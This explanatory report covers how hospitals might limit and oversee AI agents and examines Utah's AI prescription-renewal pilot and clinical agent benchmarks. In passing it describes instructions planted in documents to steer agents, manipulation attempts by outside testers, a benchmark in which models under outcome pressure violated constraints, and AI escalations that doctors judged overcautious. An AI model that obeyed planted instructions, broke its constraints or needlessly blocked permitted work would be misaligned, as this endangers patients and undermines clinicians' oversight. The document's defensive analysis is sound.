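In laboratory autoverification, software compares each test result with a set of rules, releases unremarkable results to the record without human review, and holds the rest for a technologist. For example, a normal potassium result is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre. The software releases a result of 4.1 if the same patient had 4.0 yesterday. It holds 4.9 if yesterday's result was 3.6, because a jump that large, even within the normal range, may mean that someone labelled the tube with the wrong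 name. It holds 6.8 because that level can stop the heart, and a technologist has to check it and phone the ward. It also holds a normal-looking 4.4 if red cells burst in the tube, because the potassium they leak could mask a low potassium level in the patient's blood.

The laboratory's director approves these rules, and staff test them before use and after any change. The laboratory also needs a quick way to switch them off. Testing works well here because the rules are fixed. The same result with the same history always gets the same treatment, so staff can run thousands of old results through the software and see what it would have done. The software can also take only two actions, and holding a result unnecessarily usually delays it by a few minutes.

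### What an AI agent lacks

In all of these arrangements, a qualified person approves the rule in advance, the rule defines when it applies and what it allows, and anything outside it goes back to a professional. A hospital could write similar rules for an AI agent, but cases the hospital didn't foresee would be difficult. A nurse or pharmacist uses judgement in those cases and is accountable for the result. Autoverification has no judgement, but it is predictable, so staff can find most of its mistakes beforehand. An AI agent can't be held accountable, and it isn't predictable in that way either. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may act differently even when the prompts appear identical.

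Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that delegating to software is harder than delegating to colleagues, even though nobody can inspect colleagues' minds either. The reason he gives is that institutions have built up ways of holding people to account that don't fit software.

- An employer can question or sanction a colleague who signs off on something, and she has legal and professional duties. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility.
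- People work at a pace that meetings and audits evolved to match. Agents can swamp both.
- Outsiders can steer an agent by planting instructions in documents that it reads. To steer a nurse, they would have to deceive her.
- People say when they don't know. Language models write in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds.

Dykstra concedes that delegation to people also fails, for example through groupthink and insider threats. A hospital can fix some of the differences by naming a responsible person and slowing the agent down. The last difference seems the most serious for anything like a standing order, because a protocol depends on someone noticing when it doesn't fit a patient.

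A hospital can recover some predictability by enforcing the rule outside the language model. The model proposes an action, and ordinary fixed software checks whether the rule allows it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) favours this kind of design because instructions in a prompt can't reliably protect an agent with powerful tools from text planted to manipulate it.

### Authority tiers

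The simplest such rule sorts actions into tiers with different levels of oversight. Arora and colleagues do this for their discharge system.

| Tier | What the discharge system may do |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, look up scheduling information |
| Advisory | Flag medication discrepancies and draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |

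The autonomous tier contains no write actions, so the discharge system does nothing that could directly hurt a patient until a person approves it. This is a sensible place to start, but it gives up much of the time that an agent that acts without approval might save.

The tiers also omit booking the follow-up appointment and submitting the request to the insurer, although one of the system's agents is meant to handle bookings and insurers. Any list will have gaps, so the hospital needs a default for tasks the list doesn't cover. The safer default is to prohibit them. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends that agents use only tools on an approved list.

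Tiers are also coarse, because a tier that covers "rescheduling" treats moving a routine check-up and moving a scan for suspected cancer alike, as both are the same operation in a booking system. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme in consultation with two senior practitioners, one of them from healthcare, and have not yet tested it on a real system.

Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, similarly would have agents gather information and do preparatory work while clinicians make the decisions. In one of their scenarios, an agent follows a warfarin patient's blood tests, looks for trends and possible causes such as missed doses, and alerts staff immediately to a critical value. A person must consent before the dose changes, although a pharmacist with a collaborative practice agreement could make the same decision on the same data without that consent.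 Treating the two differently makes sense if the agent, however well it performs on tests, cannot be held answerable for the decision.

### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb replace the fixed list with a test that software applies to each proposed action. They call the set of actions that pass the "delegation envelope":

D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here A is everything the agent could do, a is one possible action, and ∧ means "and". The condition σ holds if the action is what the user asked for, ε if it rests on acceptable, current evidence, π if it follows an approved method, and ι if the institution allows this actor to do it. The agent acts if the action is inside the envelope, asks if it is at the boundary, and passes the case to a person or does nothing if it is outside.

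In their business travel example, an agent may rebook a trip by itself only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. A clinic might similarly let an agent move an appointment only if the patient asked, the clinician and site stay the same, and the new date is within a week of the old one. It might also require the agent to secure the new slot before giving up the old one.

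Software often can't be certain that a condition holds. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the agent may act only if

Pr[ σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) ] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is a score for how serious the action is, and α is the confidence required, which may rise but never fall as the score increases. Suppose a clinic requires 0.90 for moving a routine eye check and 0.99 for moving a scan for suspected cancer. If an agent is 98% sure of each of four conditions and the errors are independent, it is about 92% sure that all four hold (0.98⁴). It may move the eye check but has to ask about the scan. To move the scan without asking, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each condition.

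This avoids the coarseness of tiers but requires probabilities that match how often the agent is right. A language model that reports 98% confidence may be right much less often, so the hospital would have to compare its reported confidence with outcomes in past cases. Someone also has to score how serious each action is. The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators must decide when an action needs human approval, and must never leave that decision to the agent. An agent that scored its own actions could mistake a serious one for a trivial one and act with too little confidence. Armesto and Kolb present the envelope as a research proposal and report no trial of it.

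Steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an employee may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but the company forbids the same person from doing both for one payment. A clinic might let an agent update a patient's phone number at a caller's request, and also let it text test results to the number on file. If the agent may do both in a single call, anyone who can pass for the patient on the phone can get the results. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, including the order of steps and accumulated risk. Arora and colleagues similarly forbid certain combinations of tools instead of restricting individual ones.

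An envelope can also grow unintentionally. Tightening any of the four conditions can only shrink it while the agent's tools stay the same, but connecting a new tool adds actions to A and can enlarge the envelope. A hospital that links its agents to another company's application should therefore reconsider what those agents may do, even if the policy hasn't changed.

### Identity, credentials and caps

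These limits work only if the hospital's systems can distinguish the agent from the doctor it works for. In Imprivata's survey, as reported in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026), 35% of the organisations ran agents across clinical workflows under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% mixed this with service accounts (accounts made for software), and 16% used service accounts alone. "Delegated identity" could mean a borrowed login, but it could equally mean that the system records which agent acted for which doctor, which is much better.

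A doctor's login gives her far more access than she needs for any one patient, because the hospital relies on her training and licence to restrain how she uses it. An agent with the same login has the same access but isn't restrained by training or a licence. The log also records the agent's actions under the doctor's name, so nobody can later tell her orders from the agent's. Ibrahim and Li argue that an agent should never impersonate a user. They say it should have its own identity and act only under a user's delegation, and that the system should check both at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of known agents, and refusing any agent that isn't on it.

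Access should also expire. The Ontario invitation stayed live for 15 months because nothing made it expire. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that lapse when the job is complete, and warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, since an old "allow" may no longer be valid. Bettelheim quotes an Imprivata executive who wants a "moat of credentials" that would confine an agent to one task for a specified time. Ibrahim and Li would attach conditions to the delegation itself, such as expiry after ten seconds, and would narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another. In the discharge system, the medication agent might hold a credential that lets it read one patient's chart and expires when that patient goes home.

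Hospitals can't yet buy all this as a standard product. *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government page, describes identity, authorization and delegation as still evolving. Some hospitals have built parts of it themselves. Stanford HAI's *How to build a safe secure medical AI platform* describes a single gateway that handles authorization and logging for every language-model request.

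Caps on how many actions an agent may take, and how quickly, limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Suppose a scheduling agent misreads a holiday calendar and cancels valid appointments at 1,000 an hour, and staff notice after three hours. By then 3,000 patients have lost their appointments, compared with 60 under a cap of 20 an hour. If a clerk needs six minutes to restore each booking, the cap reduces the repair time from 300 hours to six. A good way to choose a cap is therefore to estimate how many mistakes staff could correct.

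An hourly cap does not prevent errors from building up slowly in one patient. If a rule lets an agent raise a dose by up to 10% at a time and sets no other limit, six increases in a row can raise it by 77%. The rule also needs a limit on the total change.

### What the Coalition for Health AI asks for

The most detailed American guidance specific to healthcare agents comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which announced a best practice guide and a testing framework in July 2026 (CHAI, 2026). CHAI says its members include more than 200 health systems, though 75% of members describe themselves as industry.

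CHAI's *Agentic AI* calls for an identified person to vouch for an agent's output before it enters the EHR ("authenticated human attestation"). It also calls for the record to mark which data the agent added or changed. Read literally, the attestation requirement would rule out every unconfirmed write to the EHR, including a rescheduled appointment. But the guide's use cases include voice agents that book visits, so the requirement is probably meant for clinical content.

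Several of the other requests limit an agent's authority. A patient's consent should accompany their data, and an agent that receives the data must decline any work the patient never agreed to. A voice agent that hears a clinical red flag must always escalate, and nobody may tune that behaviour to improve performance figures. The guide also advises against using an agent where fixed, validated software would do. To decide what to measure, it suggests asking clinicians how they would supervise a staff member doing the same task, then adding mistakes a person would almost never make, such as silently continuing when it should stop and escalate.

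Formal approval is already falling behind the agents that staff build. One health system told CHAI's working group that its staff had built roughly three times as many agents in approved low-code tools as use cases had cleared formal review. The health system had authorised the tools, but apparently not most of the agents built with them.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* counts a task as successful only if the agent completed it within the rules. It cites a benchmark in which 12 language models, under pressure to achieve set outcomes, violated constraints at rates from 0% to 62.8%, with most at 25% or more. The framework sets no pass mark, but it calls on hospitals to count required reviews, appropriate escalations and rescues separately. This is useful because a single "intervention rate" would penalise an agent for asking when it should. The biggest gap is in data access,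 where a companion CHAI chart marks measures of unauthorised access, and of access beyond what a task needs, as missing. A hospital that follows the framework can therefore find out whether an agent broke a workflow rule more easily than whether it opened records it had no reason to see.

The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter than CHAI and would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Since nearly all patient data is sensitive, a hospital that followed this literally could hardly use agents.

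### Who can grant authority in the United States

A hospital can authorise an agent to do things that the hospital itself controls, such as moving its own appointments or sorting its own messages. Its policy can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. Outside standards for how hospitals use this authority are mostly voluntary. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes non-binding principles from CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* reports that the Joint Commission also plans a voluntary AI certification.

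Licensing law is the firmer limit. States license people to practise medicine, nursing and pharmacy, and federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" before a pharmacy dispenses a prescription drug. A hospital can let an agent prepare a prescription but can't authorise it to prescribe. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 proposed to let AI qualify as a prescriber where a state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the product, and Utah is testing prescription renewals by AI under a waiver of its own rules. Standing orders offer no obvious way around the limit, since they normally direct licensed staff. It is less clear when giving advice requires a licence. An agent that reads out the hospital's bowel-preparation instructions is probably doing clerical work, but one that works out which tablets a particular patient should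 skip seems much closer to doing a clinician's work.

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it is intended for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded administrative software, including software for appointment scheduling and billing, from that category. It also exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and it must support or advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

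In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption for software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption still requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for the recommendation, but the trials of automation bias suggest that many clinicians who can check a recommendation don't check it well enough.

An agent that changes a dose without confirmation can't meet the last two conditions, because it isn't advising a professional and nobody reviews its reasons before the change takes effect. The same agent could therefore be exempt while it drafts dose changes for a pharmacist, but become a medical device if the hospital lets it make the changes itself.

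Software regulated as a medical device can be allowed to act without confirmation. Automated insulin pumps adjust a patient's insulin every few minutes without anyone approving each change. The FDA reviewed those pumps before sale, a clinician prescribes one for a particular patient, and the software controls one drug using readings from one kind of sensor. A language-model agent with access to the patient's whole record could do far more, and its maker would have to show that it does those things safely.

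## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Utah is publicly testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions on its own authority. It is working with Doctronic, a company that offers a chatbot for health questions and video visits with doctors. Since January 2026, Utah residents who have run out of a regular medicine have been able to answer the system's questions online and pay $4 for a renewal. A doctor still approves each renewal, but the plan is for the system to send them to the pharmacy by itself.

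Doctronic argues that renewals are mostly routine, that doctors often grant them without speaking to the patient, and that delays cause people to stop taking their medicines. It also points out that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily set aside a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. All three parties signed the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* on October 23 and 24, 2025, for a 12-month term, although its title still includes the word "draft".

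Under the agreement, Doctronic's AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription. The licensing division promises three things if Doctronic keeps to the terms.

- It will not pursue the company for letting unlicensed software do this.
- It will treat the AI as meeting most telehealth rules if the AI follows the agreed procedure, and it excuses the AI from the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.
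- It will not discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, so long as the clinician does nothing else and has no direct contact with the patient.

This is a promise not to enforce certain rules, and it does not make the AI a licensed practitioner. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and an injured patient can still sue.

The AI may renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug under special legal limits because people misuse it). The patient must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, which the agreement allows to vary by drug. The original list had 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, contraceptives and vitamin C. It included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban but not warfarin, an older one.

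### From identity check to pharmacy

A request passes through six steps.

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
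4. The AI takes a history. It confirms how she takes the drug and why, and asks whether it is working, about side effects, other medicines, allergies and symptoms, and about recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates, which means passing the case to a doctor.
6. The renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

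The patient can ask for a human reviewer at any point. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, it displays a message that it can't help, with an email address for technical support. This prevents a renewal for the wrong person, but leaves a patient who may be almost out of tablets without a clinician.

Steps 2 and 3 check her account against outside information, while step 4 depends largely on what she says. Suppose she takes sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, which is on the list and can raise potassium. Nobody has told her yet that a blood test last week showed a dangerous potassium level, so she can truthfully answer that she has had the test and feels fine. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal and colleagues, who wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and found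 no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to make access to the patient's existing EHR a condition of the pilot, and compares the advantages with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, since a doctor who renews without opening the record would also miss the potassium result, although the doctor, unlike an AI without EHR access, could have opened it.

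### Three phases of review

The agreement relaxes oversight in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Only phase one has confirmation. From phase two onward, a patient could be taking the tablets before a doctor looks at the decision.

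Each group of medicines in the pilot now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state changed the rule, under which the pilot was to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The change explains why press reports differ on whether the 250 reviews cover the whole pilot or each class of medicine. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients, whatever they take, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which summarises a Politico story from January, describes 250 prescriptions in each medication class.

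The new rule is much stricter. Under the old one, blood thinners could have moved to phase two with everything else even if none of the 250 patients took one. If the groups in the new rule are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors must check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has left phase one. But the class that contains apixaban and rivaroxaban also contains aspirin, which could account for most of that class's 250 prescriptions, so the other two drugs could still leave phase one after few checks.

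Accounts of phase two also differ. Under the agreement, doctors review every case afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. The agreement is the better authority unless the state has amended this part too. The signed agreement requires Doctronic to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no pass mark, although the office says its pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate.

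The pilot was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. Although the pilot is the best-known case of an AI prescribing alone, the AI had apparently not yet done so.

The 12-month term ran out in late October 2026. The agreement lets Doctronic request one extension of up to a year, while the office's FAQ mentions up to two and says continuation isn't automatic. It is unclear whether the office granted an extension. Nonalgorithmic doesn't report a renewal, but it still described the service as open to patients on November 19, which suggests that the office granted one.

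### What the first figures show

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overcautious.

| Outcome | Per 100 cases |
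| --- | --- |
| AI recommends renewal and the doctor agrees | 65.5 |
| AI recommends renewal and the doctor wants more information | 6.5 |
| AI escalates and the doctor agrees | 19.3 |
| AI escalates and the doctor finds it overcautious | 8.7 |

The six or seven cases in the second row matter most for independent authority. In phase one, a doctor stops them to ask for something, such as a laboratory result. In phase two, they would go straight to the pharmacy with the rest of the 72 recommended renewals. The overcautious escalations in the last row are a safer kind of mistake, though they take up doctors' time and delay some patients.

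Doctronic's headline figure is 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. That leaves about two cases per 100 in which the AI recommended renewal and neither doctor was satisfied.

Both percentages can be correct, but 97% is the more flattering. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to, say, 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations. Doctors evidently differ about renewals, since the second doctor overruled the first in roughly two-thirds of the disputed cases.

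The reviewers were all Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about something, the doctor could easily miss it too. The state has since begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

In October, KUER, a public radio station in Salt Lake City, published a third set of figures, obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is at most 26%, compared with 72% in the state's data.

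The most likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. A person who asks for a drug that isn't on the list, fails the identity check or gives up halfway has made a request, but the AI never makes a recommendation. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, 600 completed renewals would correspond to about 830 assessed cases, and about 1,500 requests would have dropped out earlier. The percentages also cover different periods, and "completed" may exclude renewals that a doctor held up. The AI could also have escalated far more often after May, though nothing published suggests that.

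Whatever the explanation, the lower figure is the one to use for access to care, because a patient whose request fails at any step gets no medicine. The lower figure may also explain why the pilot was still in phase one. Fewer than 600 renewals across nine drug classes is an average of under 67 per class. At that pace, reaching 250 in every class would take nearly three years, even if the renewals were evenly distributed.

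The same data include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns in which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed close to 600 renewals, the rate is about 2%, similar to the 3% implied by the company's figure. If they reviewed fewer, the rate is higher.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. These results are reassuring about the AI and doctors working together, but they can't show how the AI would perform without doctors. Doctronic also has to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a few hundred cases without reported harm would prove little about rare harms. The status page also reports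 that outside testers found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, and that the office had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But no setting affects only the 8.7 escalations per 100 cases that were overcautious, and a looser threshold would probably also approve some of the 19 that doctors thought justified. If the company could convert only the overcautious ones, the AI would renew about 81 cases in 100. Commenting on the data, the state said it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution, which seems right.

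### The medical board's objections

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had told it about the agreement until the system was live, and called for immediate suspension. Its clinical objection was that every refill requires a professional to check the patient for side effects, new interactions and loss of effect. Without this reassessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

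Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and said he often finds that a patient's history has changed after six months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At a board meeting in March, he said he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths" (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). Other members were unhappy that doctors can't opt out of having the service renew prescriptions they wrote.

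The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and criticizes them for doing business outside a public meeting. It mainly argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was approving every renewal in phase one. It adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. KUER pointed out that the response does not give the reviewers' overall conclusions.

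The reply deals with the risk to patients in phase one but not with the board's main claim. If every refill needs a clinician's reassessment, phases two and three are wrong however well phase one goes. The board's claim is also open to challenge, because it describes good practice and many renewals in ordinary clinics fall short of that. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may well be more thorough than a hurried doctor who asks nothing. Oskowitz went further and told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which nothing in the pilot's data supports. In the company's supporting study, the AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits, but urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

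The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but the state has since moved closer to its position. The two now have a joint working group. The state also adopted the stricter count by medicine group and removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

### Who pays, and how the pilot can end

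Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Smith also worries about who would be liable for a harmful refill. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for running the system and requires it to cover any claims against the AI office and the licensing division. Patients keep their ordinary legal remedies against the company.

Some assurances in the office's FAQ are hard to reconcile with the contract. The FAQ describes an "accountable practitioner" behind every order, because each renewal is issued under a licensed doctor's name. But the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a doctor solely for lending that name, though a patient might still sue the doctor.

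The FAQ also says that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use, and must either carry insurance for AI-related malpractice or set aside their own funds to cover it. The agreement Doctronic signed in 2025 contains neither requirement. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but Jaiswal and colleagues found that its terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Patients who accept these terms have a weaker right to sue unless a court refuses to enforce them.

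Either the office or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic loses its protection when it receives notice. If Doctronic breaks an obligation, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and void the agreement if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement sets no error rate or number of injuries that would automatically pause renewals, so stopping them depends on an official noticing a problem and deciding to act.

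### Scope creep, licensing and the FDA

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, is one of the pilot's more moderate critics. In her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits it with meaningful safeguards. In an interview on Stanford Law School's site, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she says most of the drugs are low risk and courts haven't yet settled who is responsible for an AI's errors.

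Her larger concern is scope creep, by which she means two things. First, a vendor can change a product substantially after a customer adopts it, with less scrutiny than the original received. Tuning Doctronic's escalations, as the company plans to do, would be such a change. Second, approving one use makes the next easier to approve. Utah soon allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric medicines, and Doctronic hopes to add more drugs and has talked to regulators in other states.

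Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to the state's method. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, he calls it "a flawed regulatory playbook" and, TechTarget reports, argues for a licensing framework for AI (Bressman, 2026). He told the Associated Press that the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human.

There is a good case for making that explicit. A company negotiates a waiver for its own product and can propose the measures itself. A licence would hold every product to the same requirements, define what it may do, and give one body the power to withdraw permission. Requiring a substantially changed model to qualify again would also make scope creep easier to catch. But it is hard to know what to examine in software, which has no supervised clinical training and no livelihood to lose. Utah argues that pilots supply the evidence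 any such framework would need, which is plausible as long as someone independent checks that evidence.

The federal position is less settled than the state's. The FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its remit. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but federal law still requires a licensed prescriber, and Utah can't waive that requirement. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, suggested that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or require authorisation later.

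Phase one hardly tests AI action without prior confirmation, since a licensed doctor approves each prescription. In phase two, the state would rely on the argument that doctors approve renewals "through the protocol" they set for the AI. This arrangement resembles a standing order, except that no nurse or pharmacist applies the protocol to the patient before the prescription is issued.

### The October 2026 pilots

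On October 5, 2026, Utah announced agreements with three more companies. It also signed master agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health that will let them test AI tools and report back (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

August AI's pilot is the closest to Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), it covers refills of existing medicines for stable adults, with the same 30-, 60- and 90-day limits, and the system also screens patients for suicidal thoughts.

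The other two go beyond renewal. Expect Fitness uses AI to assign diagnosis codes from a questionnaire about pelvic-floor problems and then draft a home exercise plan. A physical therapist initially reviews the plan. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, grades the acne and chooses a treatment, so it can write a first prescription, whereas Doctronic can only renew an existing one.

Nolla's AI therefore makes a harder decision than Doctronic's, but with much milder drugs. It is allowed to treat only adults with mild to moderate acne, using eight topical medicines whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A wrong renewal of apixaban could kill someone, even though renewing it looks more routine than making a diagnosis. The state's stated rule is to be less willing to test a use when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that rule, the acne pilot was arguably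 the better place to start.

Doctors stop reviewing every Nolla prescription after 500 patients, compared with 1,250 in Doctronic's original agreement. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after the AI has sent them. From then on, a doctor checks at least 10% once a month.

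The state also changed how it approves pilots. Nolla met with the medical board before getting permission, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, a step that Doctronic's proposal didn't have to go through.

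## Evidence needed before an agent acts alone

Utah's plan lets doctors stop approving renewals in advance after a few hundred cases if the early results satisfy the state. Whether that is enough cases depends on what the results measure and how rare serious mistakes are.

### Accuracy, task success, agreement and outcome

Accuracy is how often an agent answers questions correctly. Task success is how often it completes every required step of a task. Agreement is how often clinicians endorse what it did, and patient outcome is whether patients end up better or worse off.

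An agent can do well on some of these measures and badly on others in the same case. Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.1, and the hospital's protocol calls for 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5. The agent finds the result, works out a dose of 40 units and recommends it in its note, but never places the order. A doctor who reads the note will agree with the dose, which is correct, but the patient goes untreated, so the task has failed. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, compared the errors of two leading models and found that this was the main way both failed to carry out actions.

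The gap between accuracy and task success can be very large. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. In each consultation, the model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. To pass, it must also take every action and ask every question on the clinician's list.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required actions taken | Whole consultation passed |
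| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 3.6% |

The last column is a harsh standard, since a good doctor might also skip a question on someone else's list. But a hospital that compared these models on diagnosis alone would see little difference between the first and last models.

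Fewer errors don't always produce a measurable benefit for patients. *AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinics in Kenya, with and without an AI tool that checked the clinician's decisions. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) argues that medical AI should be judged by whether it improves real care, and that high accuracy on old records doesn't establish this.

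Requiring trials that measure patient outcomes seems right for treatment but excessive for much clerical work. If an agent moves the right patient to a suitable appointment slot and tells her about the change, it has achieved most of the intended outcome, and a trial with a mortality endpoint is unnecessary.

### MedAgentBench

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is the starting point for agents that use health records. Two doctors wrote its 300 tasks for a simulated EHR holding the de-identified records of 100 patients. Half of the tasks ask for information, and the other half can involve a write action, such as recording a blood pressure, ordering a test or replacing potassium under the protocol described above. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 85% of the information tasks and 54% of the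 tasks that can involve a write action.

Fixed rules grade the agent by comparing its answers with a reference and checking the content of each order. The orders never reach the simulated record, because restarting the record system for every task would have taken too long. The software only checks that each order is readable and then sends the agent a success message.

Models have since nearly solved this benchmark. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for a specialised healthcare model and 93.7% for the best general-purpose model in its comparison. Audits published over the same period give reasons to be cautious about such scores.

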